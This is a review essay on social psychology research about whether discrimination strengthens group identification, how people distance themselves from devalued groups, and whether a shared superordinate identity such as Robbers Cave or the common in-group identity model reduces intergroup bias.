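Critics of the model also treat identification as something people have before they encounter discrimination, and which changes how it affects them. McCoy and Major tested this in two experiments published in 2003. *Attributions to Discrimination and Self-Esteem* (Eccleston and Major, 2006) summarizes one of them, in which women received a negative evaluation from a man who was either sexist or not. Women who identified weakly with women as a group had higher self-esteem if he was sexist, as the discounting argument predicts. His sexism made no difference to the self-esteem of women who identified strongly.

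In the other experiment, McCoy and Major gave Latino participants evidence that discrimination against their ethnic group was either widespread or rare. When it was described as widespread, strong identifiers had lower self-esteem and felt more depressed and threatened than weak identifiers. When it was described as rare, strong identifiers tended to feel slightly better than weak identifiers. McCoy and Major argue that people who see a group as part of themselves experience a threat to the group as a threat to themselves. On this account, identification is a moderator, a condition that makes an effect stronger or weaker. The rejection-identification model instead treats it as a mediator, a result of discrimination that in turn affects well-being.

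Group identity can both affect how people react to discrimination and grow stronger because of it. Eccleston and Major note that in the 2003 experiments, evidence of prejudice also increased identification, particularly among people who already identified strongly. A Latina who cares about her ethnic group could therefore be hurt more by news of discrimination and also become more attached to her group because of it.

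In *The costs of caring*, Eliezer, Major and Mendes (2010) looked for the same effect in people's physical responses. Several weeks before the experiment, they asked white female students how important being a woman was to them. Each student then read an article saying either that sexism was common, with more than 80 percent of men holding sexist attitudes, or that it was rare. She summarized the article in a three-minute speech to a camera, did a distracting task with numbers and rested for five minutes. Meanwhile, sensors recorded how much blood her heart pumped and how far her small blood vessels tightened. In people who feel threatened, the vessels tighten and the heart pumps little or no more blood than at rest.

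The final analysis included 61 women. During the speech, those who had read that sexism was common tended to show the pattern of threat, however important their sex was to them. During the rest period, the pattern lasted longer in women whose sex was important to them, and they also reported more anxiety. Eliezer and colleagues think these women may have kept brooding about the article. The experiment does not show whether they would have recovered better in the long run, for example by talking to other women about it.

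Eccleston and Major tried to fit these ideas together in a survey of 160 Latino students. The survey used five of the ten imagined events from the 1999 study, including the slow waiter, the apartment manager and being turned down for a date by someone of another ethnicity. On average, the students put the chance that prejudice was the cause at 36 percent. They then assumed prejudice was the cause and rated how much control they would have over it, how likely it was to continue, how much of their lives it would affect and how severe its impact would be. They also answered questions about their self-esteem and how important their ethnic group was to them.

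Students who identified more strongly blamed prejudice more often (a correlation of .33), but blaming prejudice had almost no correlation with self-esteem (.01). The researchers then compared several causal models. In the model that put identity first, identification led people to blame prejudice, which led them to expect discrimination to be severe and affect much of their lives (a path coefficient of .36). This expectation, in turn, lowered their self-esteem (-.18). The model fit very well, with a chi-square of 2.24 for 6 degrees of freedom. Multiplying the two coefficients shows that blaming prejudice had only a small indirect effect on self-esteem, about -.06.

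The diagram based on the rejection-identification model, in which blaming prejudice strengthened identification, fit badly (a chi-square of 18.62 for 5 degrees of freedom). But it lacked an arrow that the successful diagram had, from blaming prejudice to expecting severe effects. Without that arrow, the diagram implied a correlation between the two of only .33 × .19, or about .06, while the correlation in the data was about .36. This gap probably explains most of the poor fit. Reversing only the arrow between identification and blame in the successful diagram would have left its fit unchanged. Eccleston and Major say they cannot tell from their data which came first.

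In a third diagram, which also fit well, identification changed the strength of the other effects. The link between blaming prejudice and expecting severe effects was weaker among strong identifiers (.22) than among weak ones (.49). The difference was not quite significant, but it suggests that identification protected people, which is the opposite of what McCoy and Major found in their experiment with Latinos.

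Part of the explanation may be that researchers measure different aspects of identification. Eliezer and colleagues found that placing importance on being a woman prolonged the threat response, but feeling good about being a woman did not. McCoy and Major likewise found that people who considered their group more important had lower self-esteem when they faced discrimination, and that liking the group made no difference. This could explain why positive feelings about their background protected the adolescents in *Chinese Migrant Adolescents’ Perceived Discrimination and Psychological Well-Being*. The estimated effect of discrimination on their collective self-esteem was -.25 when these feelings were strong and -.56 when they were weak.

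### Leaving a devalued group

Both sides of this dispute assume that people stay in their group, but some would rather leave. In Naomi Ellemers's laboratory experiments, members of low-status groups identified less with their group if they could leave it. She and her colleagues also told participants that they personally had high, average or low ability, and those in low-status groups identified less with their group the more able they believed they were. In a related experiment, being able to leave their group led people to try to improve their own position instead of the group's.

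So the most capable people, who might otherwise have helped a low-status group, were the most likely to turn away from it. These groups had low status but did not face prejudice, so the experiments do not show that discrimination drives talented people away. But they suggest that a group may grow stronger when prejudice keeps all its members out, and may lose its few exceptional members when prejudice lets them through.

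Women and ethnic minorities usually cannot leave their group, but they can present themselves as unlike the rest of it. Belle Derks, Colette van Laar and Ellemers call this self-group distancing. In a 2011 experiment with 63 senior policewomen in the Netherlands, they and a colleague reminded some of the women of gender bias at work. The reminder led those who identified weakly with women to describe themselves in more masculine terms and play down discrimination, while those who identified strongly became more motivated to improve opportunities for other women. Derks and her colleagues later reported similar distancing among Hindustani workers in the Netherlands who identified weakly with their ethnic group.

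These results challenge the common view that successful women distance themselves from other women simply because of their personality. They also suggest that members of the same group can respond to bias in opposite ways, depending on how attached they were to the group beforehand. An average across all the policewomen could have hidden both responses. Questionnaires about identification can also miss distancing, because people may lose interest in their group's customs or stop supporting its campaigns while still calling themselves members.

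Believing that anyone can get ahead through individual effort can also affect whether people see discrimination. Major and colleagues describe experiments in which someone from a higher-status group rejected participants in favor of another member of that higher-status group. The more strongly women held this belief, the less they blamed discrimination when a male manager chose a man over them (a coefficient of -.38). Latino students rejected by a white student showed a similar tendency, though it was not quite significant.

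Leaving a group may be harder than it looks. In *Identity change and economic mobility*, Muñoz Herrera randomly assigned people to a majority or a minority and had them play a game in which they gained by coordinating with each other. In theory, minority members could improve their position by adopting the majority's identity. But majority members discriminated against those who had switched if they also met minority members who had not. A person's ability to leave a group may therefore depend on whether its other members leave too, and those who try to leave may face the same rejection as those who stay.

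### Turning away from the nation

The rejection-disidentification model holds that immigrants who experience discrimination come to identify less with the nation they live in, or actively reject it as part of who they are. An immigrant in Finland who insists that she is not Finnish and never will be is disidentifying in this sense, while one who has never thought much about being Finnish is only indifferent.

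People who turn away from the nation may also come to identify more strongly with their ethnic group. In a 2007 study of Turkish-Dutch Muslims, Maykel Verkuyten and Ali Aslan Yildiz found that those who felt more rejected identified more with their ethnic and religious groups and less with the Netherlands. But the two changes need not go together. Someone who already feels completely Turkish can't feel much more so, but can still stop feeling Dutch. Someone with little attachment to either group may distance themselves from the country without turning to another group.

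*When Psychological Contract Is Violated*, by Jasinskaja-Lahti, Celikkol and colleagues, examines the consequences of disidentification among Russian speakers in Estonia (482 people), Finland (254) and Norway (219). Respondents reported their experience of ethnic discrimination, their identification as Russian and with the nation, their trust in and attitudes toward the national majority, and their willingness to act against injustice toward their own group. In all three countries, people who perceived more discrimination had more negative attitudes toward the majority and were more willing to act, as did people who identified more strongly as Russians.

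Disidentification and distrust accounted for much of the link between discrimination and negative attitudes. Both were also associated with less willingness to act, so immigrants who had turned away from the nation tended to be hostile but passive. Discrimination therefore seems to have two opposing links with action, as it does with well-being in the rejection-identification model. People who saw more discrimination were generally readier to confront it, but those who had turned away from the nation were less ready than they would otherwise have been. One plausible reason is that people demand fair treatment from a country when they think they have a claim on it and expect to be heard.

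Like most of the evidence for the rejection-identification model, the survey does not show whether perceived discrimination or people's level of identification came first. A Russian speaker in Estonia who never felt Estonian may be quicker to see discrimination there, just as strong identifiers were in the experiments with ambiguous prejudice. The pattern was the same in three countries, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to one of them, but that does not establish the order.

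### What the rival views predict

If identity comes first, people who receive the same ambiguous treatment should describe it differently depending on how much they already identified with their group. The rejection-identification model does not predict this. A strong version of the identity-first view also predicts that worse discrimination will not change identification. The moderator version predicts that undeniable, widespread discrimination will do the most harm to people whose group matters most to them, whereas Branscombe and colleagues expect it to harm everyone and identification to make up for part of the harm.

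If targets withdraw, discrimination should weaken identification among people who have a way out, especially if they are able and not very attached to the group. This could also produce the positive correlation found in surveys, even if discrimination made no one identify more strongly. The weakly identified policewomen played down discrimination as they distanced themselves from other women. In a survey, women like them would report little discrimination and weak identification, while strong identifiers would report a lot of both.

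The rejection-disidentification model predicts that discrimination weakens minority members' attachment to the nation, a change that a questionnaire covering only attachment to the minority group cannot detect. It also implies that discrimination can make people more hostile to the majority without making them more willing to act together.

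## The case for a larger shared identity

If people treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, one remedy is to change whom they count as outsiders. The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio built the common in-group identity model on this idea, drawing on social identity theory and self-categorization theory. Recategorization occurs when members of two groups come to see themselves as one larger group, such as a school, company or nation. Former outsiders should then benefit from the favoritism people show their in-group.

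### The Robbers Cave experiment

An older study had shown that hostile groups can become friendly when they need each other. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes a summer camp in Oklahoma where the researchers formed two groups of boys aged about 11 and 12. The boys had never met, and the researchers had chosen them for their similar backgrounds, so the groups had nothing to quarrel about. A tournament with prizes soon turned the groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, against each other. They insulted each other, raided each other's cabins and wanted no more contact.

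The researchers began by simply bringing the groups together. Seven times over two days, the boys ate, watched films or set off firecrackers in the same place and could sit with anyone they liked. They kept to their own groups, and at one lunch the groups threw rolls and mashed potatoes at each other.

The researchers then introduced superordinate goals, which Sherif defines in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* as goals that groups in conflict find compelling but cannot reach separately. The staff secretly shut off the camp's water and stuffed sacking into the faucet of the storage tank. Both groups searched the pipeline, and thirsty boys from each took turns trying to clear the faucet. When the water came, the Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had not brought canteens. But that evening the boys were throwing food at each other again.

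Over the next few days, the groups worked on more shared tasks. They pooled money for a film, exchanged missing tent parts, and used the rope from their earlier tug-of-war to pull a truck that the driver pretended he could not start. On the first pull, nearly all the Eagles held one side of the rope and nearly all the Rattlers the other, but by the second pull they had mixed.

The boys' opinions of the other group improved a great deal. After the tournament, 6.4 percent of the Rattlers' friendship choices went to Eagles, and by the end of the camp 36.4 percent did. The share of Eagles' choices that went to Rattlers rose from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. The researchers also asked the boys whom they disliked most. The share of Rattlers' answers that named Eagles fell from 75 to 15 percent, and the share of Eagles' answers that named Rattlers fell from 95 to 47 percent.

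Sherif and colleagues had no comparison group that spent the same extra days together without shared tasks. Some of the change may therefore have come from time passing, or from the trip away from camp during which much of the mixing happened. When the boys returned, they again lined up for supper in two groups, although they then sat down together.

It is also unclear whether the boys ever thought of themselves as one group. Each group paid $3.50 toward the film, so each of the 9 Eagles owed 39 cents and each of the 11 Rattlers owed 31. The boys thought this was fair, which suggests they were cooperating as two groups. Sherif attributed the improvement to the groups' need for each other, not to a new identity.

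### From two groups to one

Gaertner and Dovidio think that common goals, a common fate or cooperation reduce bias largely by changing how people picture those involved, whether as two groups, one group, two subgroups within a larger group, or separate individuals. *Superordinate and Subgroup Identification as Predictors of Intergroup Evaluation* (Stone and Crisp, 2007) lists other conditions that can create a common identity, including similar clothing, a good mood and a threat to both groups.

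The model also predicts how bias should fall. Marilynn Brewer concluded in a 1979 review that favoritism usually comes from thinking better of one's own group, not from thinking worse of others. When people divide others into groups, they feel closer to insiders and about the same toward outsiders. People who stop thinking in groups should therefore lose some of their warmth toward former insiders, while those who come to see both groups as one larger group should become warmer toward former outsiders.

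Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, tested this on 360 students. In groups of three, the students imagined that their plane had crashed in the Minnesota woods in January, and ranked ten salvaged items by their importance for survival. Each group chose a name for itself and then met another group of three, in one of three arrangements:

- In the one-group condition, the students sat in alternating seats around one table, chose a new name for all six and agreed on a joint ranking. They could qualify for a $10 lottery by doing better than another group of six, supposedly meeting elsewhere on campus.
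- In the two-groups condition, each group kept its name and its own side of the table, and the two competed with each other for the lottery.
- In the separate-individuals condition, the students sat at six separate tables with their backs to the center of the room, used nicknames and competed individually.

Afterward, the students rated how likable, honest, cooperative and valuable the others had been, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages.

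| Condition | Original group | Other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 |
| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 |
| Separate individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 |

Bias was lower in both conditions that blurred the original groups, mostly for the reasons the researchers had predicted. Students whose groups were merged liked the former outsiders more than students in the two-groups condition did (5.31 against 4.90), and liked their original partners about as much (5.56 against 5.59). Students in the separate-individuals condition gave everyone lower ratings, and the drop was larger for their original partners.

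The students also said whom they would choose as leader if the emergency were real. Two of the five other students were original partners, so a student with no favoritism would choose an original partner 40 percent of the time. Excluding students who chose themselves, merged students chose an original partner 37 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent in the two-groups condition and 54 percent among the separate individuals. Treating people as individuals therefore did not stop them from preferring a familiar partner as leader.

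These results fit the model, but the merged students differed from the others in several ways. They were cooperating instead of competing, and before they filled in the questionnaire they learned that they had beaten the other group of six. Winning may have put them in a good mood. Gaertner and colleagues reply that a good mood should also have raised the ratings of the original partners, but those ratings did not rise. They also cite an earlier experiment by Gaertner and Dovidio in which both groups always cooperated and only the seating varied. Students who sat among members of the other group felt more like one group and showed less favoritism when choosing a leader, though the effect on liking was weaker.

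In another experiment, Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1990) directly tested whether cooperation reduces bias by leading people to see two groups as one. Stone and Crisp cite the paper, *How Does Cooperation Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, as evidence that this shift explains why people come to think better of former outsiders.

### Helping former outsiders

Giving someone a higher rating requires no sacrifice, and people's attitudes only partly predict what they do. Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues report in *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior* that white Americans' racial prejudice correlates at only .32 with discriminatory behavior toward Black people. They therefore also tested whether recategorization makes people more helpful.

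Researchers in a 1997 experiment divided students into "overestimators" and "underestimators", supposedly two personality types, and then either merged the groups or kept them apart. Each student later heard a recording of a woman who was too ill to finish an important project. The students could then offer to put up posters for her. Those in separate groups offered to put up an average of 4.83 posters if she belonged to their own group and 2.25 if she belonged to the other. Among students whose groups had merged, the averages were 3.08 if she came from their original group and 3.92 if she came from the other.

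Merging the groups removed the bias, but it did not make the students more generous overall. The average across both kinds of recipient was about 3.5 posters whether or not the researchers had merged the groups. Students in merged groups gave more help to former outsiders and less to members of their original group. In the 1989 ratings, by contrast, former outsiders were rated higher and former insiders almost no lower. People can like someone new without liking others less, but time for putting up posters is limited, as are jobs and apartments.

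Nier and others tested the model outside the laboratory, at a University of Delaware football game. Black and white interviewers wore a hat from either Delaware or the visiting university and asked arriving fans questions about food. The fans' clothes showed which team they supported. White fans agreed to talk to a Black interviewer 59 percent of the time when the interviewer's hat matched their team, and 36 percent when it did not. For white interviewers, the figures were 44 and 37 percent, which did not differ significantly.

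So a shared identity can make white people more helpful to a Black stranger. The experiment is weaker evidence that it reduces racial bias, because white fans showed no such bias toward interviewers from the rival university. They agreed to talk to Black and white interviewers about equally often (36 and 37 percent). The researchers also met too few Black fans to learn how they responded.

### Keeping both identities

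A Black student who supports Delaware is still Black and may not want to choose between the two identities. Gaertner and Dovidio therefore extended their model to include dual identity, in which people hold both the larger shared identity and the smaller group identity. Americans with a dual identity would see Black and white people as distinct groups within the same nation.

Dovidio and colleagues found that minority members tend to prefer a dual identity, while majority members tend to prefer a single one. Similarly, in research on immigration, majorities more often favor assimilation and minorities more often favor multiculturalism.

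*Commonality and the Complexity of “We”* (Dovidio, Gaertner and Saguy, 2009) explains these preferences by each group's interests. The majority wants to preserve a system that benefits it, and a single identity draws attention away from the differences between groups. Minorities want to improve their position, and a dual identity lets them belong to the larger group while keeping those differences in view. Majority members may also prefer a single identity for the simpler reason that they give up little by adopting it, since the larger group's habits and values are often their own. Minority members may lose customs and ties that matter to them.

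In a 1999 experiment, Dovidio, Gaertner and Johnson showed white students at Colgate University a videotaped interview with a likable Black student whom they expected to meet. Depending on the version, he said he saw himself primarily as a Colgate student, a Black person, a Black Colgate student or a unique individual. White students who heard him call himself a Colgate student expressed the least prejudice toward Black people in general and volunteered the most hours to help a Black student organization. The dual identity of Black Colgate student had neither effect. Prejudice tended to be highest in that condition, although it was not significantly higher than when he called himself a Black person or a unique individual.

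This is a problem for dual identity as a remedy, because the form of shared identity that minorities tend to prefer did little to win over the majority. But the white students were reacting to a few words from a stranger, and they might respond differently to a Black friend or colleague.

### When merging groups increases bias

People also want their group to be distinct from others, and merging it into a larger one can threaten that. In three experiments, Crisp, Stone and Hall (2006, *Recategorization and subgroup identification*) found that bias increased after such a merger among people who identified strongly with their original group, but not among others. When a fourth experiment kept the original groups visible within the larger one, strong identifiers no longer became more biased, and overall bias was at its lowest.

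Stone and Crisp asked whether identifying with the larger group has the opposite effect. They had 85 British students read that Britain might merge into a "United States of Europe" and that British people should give up "outdated notions of their special status". The students then said how they would feel about working in a mainly British or mainly French team. They favored the British team more the more strongly they identified as British (a coefficient of .43), and less the more strongly they identified as European (-.39).

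Students who identified more strongly as British liked the British team more, but the strength of their identification had almost no relation to their feelings about the French (-.04). They preferred their own side without extra hostility to the other, which fits Brewer's account of favoritism.

The text about Europe was rather insulting, and that alone could have provoked people who were proud to be British. Stone and Crisp answer that Crisp and colleagues found the same effects with a simple label for the larger group. In Stone and Crisp's later studies, European identification predicted lower bias only when they had drawn attention to the shared European identity, while British identification predicted more bias either way.

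The usual reply to this objection is to create a larger identity without erasing the smaller ones. *Intergroup Leadership*, a review of how to lead divided groups, recommends this because blurring the boundaries between subgroups can provoke the conflict a leader wants to prevent. *Abrahamic Family or Start-Up Nation?* discusses the same idea for Jews and Muslims, who could see themselves as separate members of one family of religions. It also notes that a common identity may threaten minorities in particular.

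If the rejection-identification model is right, discrimination makes this problem worse by producing more of the strong identifiers who react badly to a merger. The people with the best reasons to want better treatment might then be the hardest to bring into a larger group. Keeping their own group visible should make it easier for them to join, but the Colgate experiment suggests it may also make the majority less welcoming.

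### Whose traits define the larger group

Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel raised another objection with their in-group projection model. They argue that people tend to see their own group's traits as typical of the larger group, so a larger identity can give them a new standard for looking down on others. A German who pictures the typical European as much like a German may see Poles as less European, and think less of them for it. Without the shared category, the same difference would only make Poles seem foreign.

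Curtis (2024), in *European identity's effect on immigration attitudes*, tested the two models against each other with surveys in Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom. Stronger identification with Europe almost always went with more favorable attitudes toward immigrants, even among the people most likely to project their own traits onto Europe. This favors Gaertner and Dovidio's model, although tolerant people may simply find it easier to feel European. Curtis also notes that earlier evidence supports both models, and that projection seems to occur only under certain conditions.

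### Outsiders and common enemies

A larger group still excludes some people, and it may need an opponent to hold it together. The merged students in the 1989 experiment were trying to beat another group of six, and the football fans had a rival university. At a camp in 1949, Sherif successfully united hostile groups against a common enemy. He chose not to repeat this at Robbers Cave because uniting some groups against others leads to larger conflicts in the long run.

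*An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis* found that exposure to a common enemy can also increase political polarization in the United States. Its explanation resembles in-group projection. Each party can suspect the other's members of siding with the enemy and conclude that they are not proper Americans. The paper predicts that more positive reminders of being American, such as Fourth of July celebrations, are more likely to bring people together.

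The Robbers Cave experiment suggests that people can unite against an opponent that isn't human. The boys worked together to deal with a water shortage and a stalled truck, and one of them shouted that they had won the "tug-of-war against the truck". *Self-transcendent emotions and global identity in the context of a global threat* cites research suggesting that climate change and pandemics can lead people to identify with humanity as a whole. But a shared threat does not always have this effect, since some people responded to the COVID-19 pandemic by blaming Asians.

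### How large and lasting the effects are

The evidence for the model comes mostly from brief experiments, often with groups formed less than an hour earlier. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research in *The Psychological Effects and Influencing Factors Of Common Ingroup Identity* and found that a common identity can reduce prejudice and increase helping, but can also reduce trust and increase hostility. They report that the benefits can be short-lived when the original groups matter a lot to people, as race and religion often do. They think researchers need to retest the contradictory results.

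*(Not) part of the team* shows that an old division can survive inside a new group. The researchers put white South Africans in arbitrary teams with both Black and white members. Participants felt more empathy for their own team-mates than for the other team, as the model predicts. But race still affected their empathy, including for their own team-mates.

The results are more encouraging for political parties. Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2024) tested 25 ways of reducing hostility between Democrats and Republicans in a study of 32,059 Americans. Emphasizing identities that both sides share was among the most effective. According to the review *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, the successful messages appealed to being American or to a shared exhaustion with political conflict. However, treatments that corrected false beliefs about the other party reduced support for undemocratic practices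 the most. A message that makes people feel warmer toward their opponents may therefore not be the best way to change how they are willing to treat those opponents.

It is less clear how long such changes last. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* found that a friendly conversation about a perfect day with someone from the other party greatly reduced dislike of that party, but the effect faded within three months. These conversations brought people into contact without necessarily giving them a shared identity. In *How to reduce partisan animosity*, Grossmann (2023) introduces an interview with Robb Willer about the 25 treatments by reporting that their effects lasted.

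A reduction in prejudice also does not prove that people have changed how they sort others into groups. In *Reconsidering Categorization-Related Inferences from Multicultural and Colorblind Prejudice Reduction Interventions*, Becker, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2025) examined texts that researchers often use to make people pay more or less attention to group differences. They found signs that the texts do not change this attention as intended, and that some texts present group relations as more beneficial than others do. The 1989 experiment provides stronger evidence on this point because the researchers asked students how they had pictured the six people present. In the one-group condition, 72 percent said it had felt like one group.

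Changes as large as those at Robbers Cave are rare. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered* (Lowe, 2025) combined experiments on contact between groups and found an average improvement of only 0.08 standard deviations, equivalent to raising the share of people who give a favorable answer from 50 to 54 percent. Gaertner and Dovidio expect common goals and cooperation to turn two groups into one, but according to Lowe, a lack of these conditions does not explain the small effects.

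The Rattlers and the Eagles were also equals, unlike most majorities and minorities. They came from similar families, lived in the same camp and stood to gain about equally from a working truck. *Promoting prosocial behavior in an unequal world* argues that when one group has far more resources than another, members of both may feel too different to take up a shared goal.

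## Whether discrimination causes identification, and when

If discrimination made more people identify strongly with their group, Gaertner and Dovidio's remedy, a larger shared identity, would be harder to apply. Researchers cannot tell whether it does by surveying people only once, yet most studies still do this. Piccinelli, Vauclair and Dollner Moreira (2024), in *The Role of Perceived Forms of Discrimination Within the Psychological Acculturation Process*, reviewed 143 studies of adult first-generation immigrants. Eighty percent of the studies surveyed people only once, treated discrimination as a cause from the start, or did both. Researchers also studied identity much less than other outcomes. Piccinelli and colleagues argue that researchers should also treat perceived discrimination as a possible result of how immigrants adapt.

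Researchers can better test whether perceived discrimination strengthens group identification, or the reverse, by using experiments or repeated surveys. Experiments can change how much discrimination people perceive, and surveys of the same people over time can show which changes first.

### Experiments

Jetten, Branscombe and colleagues (2001), in *Rebels with a Cause*, studied people with body piercings. In a survey, those who perceived more discrimination tried harder to set their group apart from the mainstream, and their stronger identification accounted for the link. In an experiment, participants who were led to perceive more discrimination against people with piercings came to identify more strongly with the group. Because the researchers decided who would perceive more discrimination, any tendency of strong identifiers to notice it more quickly cannot explain this result.

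The experiment also counts against the idea that people leave a devalued group whenever they can. Someone with an eyebrow ring can take it out before a job interview, yet the participants identified more strongly with their group.

But people choose to have piercings, and some do so because they want to look different. They may take mainstream disapproval as a sign that the piercing has had the effect they wanted. A Black couple refused an apartment by a racist landlord get no such satisfaction, and they lose a place to live. People with piercings may also have given little thought to one another as a group, so an experiment can easily strengthen their identification with it. Someone born into a low caste has usually known since childhood how others see the group, and a reminder in a laboratory adds little. The experiment therefore shows that discrimination can strengthen identification,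 but it is a poor guide to how much it does so for race or caste.

Nguyen, Wellman and Beam (2026), in *Neither Asian nor American*, tested the model on an ethnic minority during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020, 255 Asian Americans read an invented news article about discrimination against Asians, health discrimination against Black people, or climate change. In January 2022, 235 US-born Asian Americans read either the article about discrimination against Asians or the one about climate change. Both groups then answered questions about how important being Asian and being American were to them, and how they felt about each. The 2022 participants also answered these questions about their specific ethnic group, such as Chinese or Korean, because many Asian Americans feel closer to that group than to Asians in general.

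Reading about discrimination against Asians did not make people identify more strongly as Asian or with their ethnic group. In the 2020 experiment, the relation between past discrimination and Asian identification differed somewhat between the three articles (p = .044), but the analysis as a whole explained so little that the researchers disregarded this difference. Participants could have identified more strongly, since their average Asian identification was 5.04 in 2020 and 5.21 in 2022 on a seven-point scale.

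American identification was more responsive. Among participants who read about discrimination against Asians, each additional point of personally experienced discrimination was associated with identifying less as American, by 0.54 points in 2020 and 0.45 points in 2022. Among those who read about the climate, there was no significant relation in either year. The researchers registered this prediction in advance for the 2022 experiment, though not for the 2020 one, so the finding is unlikely to be due to chance.

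Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that Asian Americans responded to discrimination by distancing themselves from being American is only partly right. In 2022, average American identification did not differ significantly between the two groups of readers. If the article left the average unchanged but made the relation between identification and past discrimination steeper, it must have raised American identification among people who had experienced little discrimination and lowered it among those who had experienced a lot. The published figures imply that identification was roughly .7 points higher for people one standard deviation below the average in past discrimination, and lower by about the same amount for people one standard deviation above it. Perhaps people who have met little hostility feel fortunate when they read about it, or want to insist on being American.

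These experiments could also have missed a modest increase in Asian identification. The 2022 experiment had an 85 percent chance of detecting a difference of about .4 standard deviations between its two groups, but a much smaller chance of detecting a difference half that size. Most participants must already have known that some Americans blamed Asians for the virus, so the article could remind them of this but could hardly change what they believed about their place in American society.

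Nguyen and colleagues suggest the type of discrimination may matter. Americans often treat Asian Americans as permanent foreigners, and people who shout "go back to China" at them are rejecting their claim to be American. Nguyen and colleagues think their results may not apply to groups such as African Americans, whom others stigmatize but still see as American.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Reminders of low standing or prejudice strengthened identification among gay men and Latinos, but hearing that a grader was prejudiced did not, on average, strengthen it among women.

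*When does it hurt?* (Bourguignon, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2015) examined what happens when a stigmatized group seems hard to leave. The researchers showed 267 unemployed people a photograph of adults who had supposedly taken a training course, with 60 percent of the faces circled. Depending on the version, participants read in the caption that the circled people had later found a job, failed to find one, or stayed in touch. The captions changed how open participants thought the job market was, but not how strongly they identified with unemployed people.

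This is weak evidence against an effect, because the questionnaire measured identification poorly. Its reliability, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, was .53, and researchers usually want at least .70. One of its 11 statements was "it pleases me to be unemployed", and a person can feel strong solidarity with other unemployed people without agreeing.

### Following the same people over time

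The rejection-identification model is about prejudice that lasts for years, but experiments last only minutes. Panel studies come closer to that timescale because they question the same people repeatedly. Researchers usually use cross-lagged analysis to test whether people who report more discrimination in one survey identify more strongly with their group in the next than people who started with equally strong identification but reported less discrimination. They also test the reverse, whether strong identifiers later report more discrimination than weak identifiers who initially reported the same amount.

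Ramos, Cassidy and colleagues (2012), in *A longitudinal investigation of the rejection-identification hypothesis*, followed 113 international students for two years. Perceived discrimination predicted later identification with their minority group, but identification did not predict later perceptions of discrimination. The researchers measured three components of identification and found the effect specifically in the cognitive ones, which concern how far people think of themselves as group members. A student who keeps being rejected may therefore think of herself as a foreigner more often without becoming fonder of other foreigners.

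Ramos and colleagues concluded that discrimination causes identification and not the reverse, but their study, with 113 participants, was small for such a firm conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that their own survey, which was the same size, could reliably detect only correlations of about .28 or more. Identification may well have had an effect on perceived discrimination that was too small for Ramos and colleagues to detect.

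Other panel studies did find that effect. A longitudinal study of 510 people by Begeny and Huo supports a sequence in which people who feel valued by their ethnic or sexual minority group come to see the group as more central to who they are, then view everyday encounters through that identity and perceive more discrimination. *The costs of peer ethnic discrimination* (Karataş, Vietze and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2003 study by Sellers and Shelton, in which young American adults who placed more importance on their ethnic identity tended to perceive more discrimination.

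Researchers who study adolescents divide ethnic identity into other parts. Exploration is finding out about one's ethnic group, and commitment is having a settled sense of what belonging to it means. Centrality is the group's importance to a person's self-image, and private regard is how good the person feels about belonging to it. Some researchers call this positive feeling affirmation.

Karataş and colleagues describe a study by Meca and others in which adolescents who were more committed to their group identity later perceived more discrimination, and those who perceived more discrimination later explored that identity more. Gonzales-Backen and others expected both exploration and commitment to make adolescents perceive more discrimination, but found this only for exploration. Exploration and perceived discrimination could plausibly increase each other. A girl whose classmates mock her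 family's language may start asking her grandparents about the past, and what they tell her may help her recognize later insults.

*Changes in Turkish- and Resettler-origin Adolescents’ Acculturation Profiles of Identification* followed 1,016 ethnic minority students in Germany for three years and sorted them into types according to their identification. At the start, students who reported more discrimination were more likely to belong to the integrated type than to the type with medium or low ethnic identification. But discrimination did not predict who later moved from one type to another. Discrimination may have had its effect before the study began, or students who identified more strongly may have been quicker to notice it. The method can also miss changes in identification, because a student can become much more attached to her group without changing type.

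Attachment to the nation seems to change more readily. Nguyen and colleagues cite a longitudinal study by Jasinskaja-Lahti, Liebkind and Solheim in which immigrants identified less with their new country after experiencing discrimination.

### Why comparing people can mislead

*The Socialization of Perceived Discrimination in Ethnic Minority Groups* explains a weakness of cross-lagged analysis, which is that it mixes lasting differences between people with changes in the same person. For example, children whose families talk a lot about both their heritage and racism may score high on identification and perceived discrimination in every survey, even though neither has affected the other. Controlling for the first survey's answers removes only part of these lasting differences, because a single set of answers is an imperfect measure of what someone is usually like.

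Suppose Lucía usually rates discrimination at 5 and her identification at 8 on a ten-point scale, while Marco usually rates them at 2 and 4. One year Lucía has a hostile teacher and rates discrimination at 7, and the next year her identification falls to 7. She still scores far above Marco on both, so comparing the two of them suggests that discrimination strengthens identification, although the change in Lucía's own ratings suggests that it weakened hers.

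Within-person analysis makes the second comparison. Researchers estimate each person's usual levels of discrimination and identification, then test whether a year with more discrimination than usual is followed by a year with stronger or weaker identification than usual. Family background, personality and anything else that stays the same over time cannot produce such a result.

Cheon and Yip (2019), in *Longitudinal Associations between Ethnic/Racial Identity and Discrimination among Asian and Latinx Adolescents*, applied both methods to three years of data from 139 Asian and 102 Latino adolescents in the United States. The within-person model fit the data better. Discrimination and identity affected each other, through exploration and commitment among the Asian adolescents and through private regard and centrality among the Latino adolescents. According to Karataş and colleagues' summary,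 a rise in discrimination made being Latino more central to the Latino adolescents, as the rejection-identification model predicts. But those who came to feel better about being Latino later perceived less discrimination, whereas they would have perceived more if identification simply made people more alert to it.

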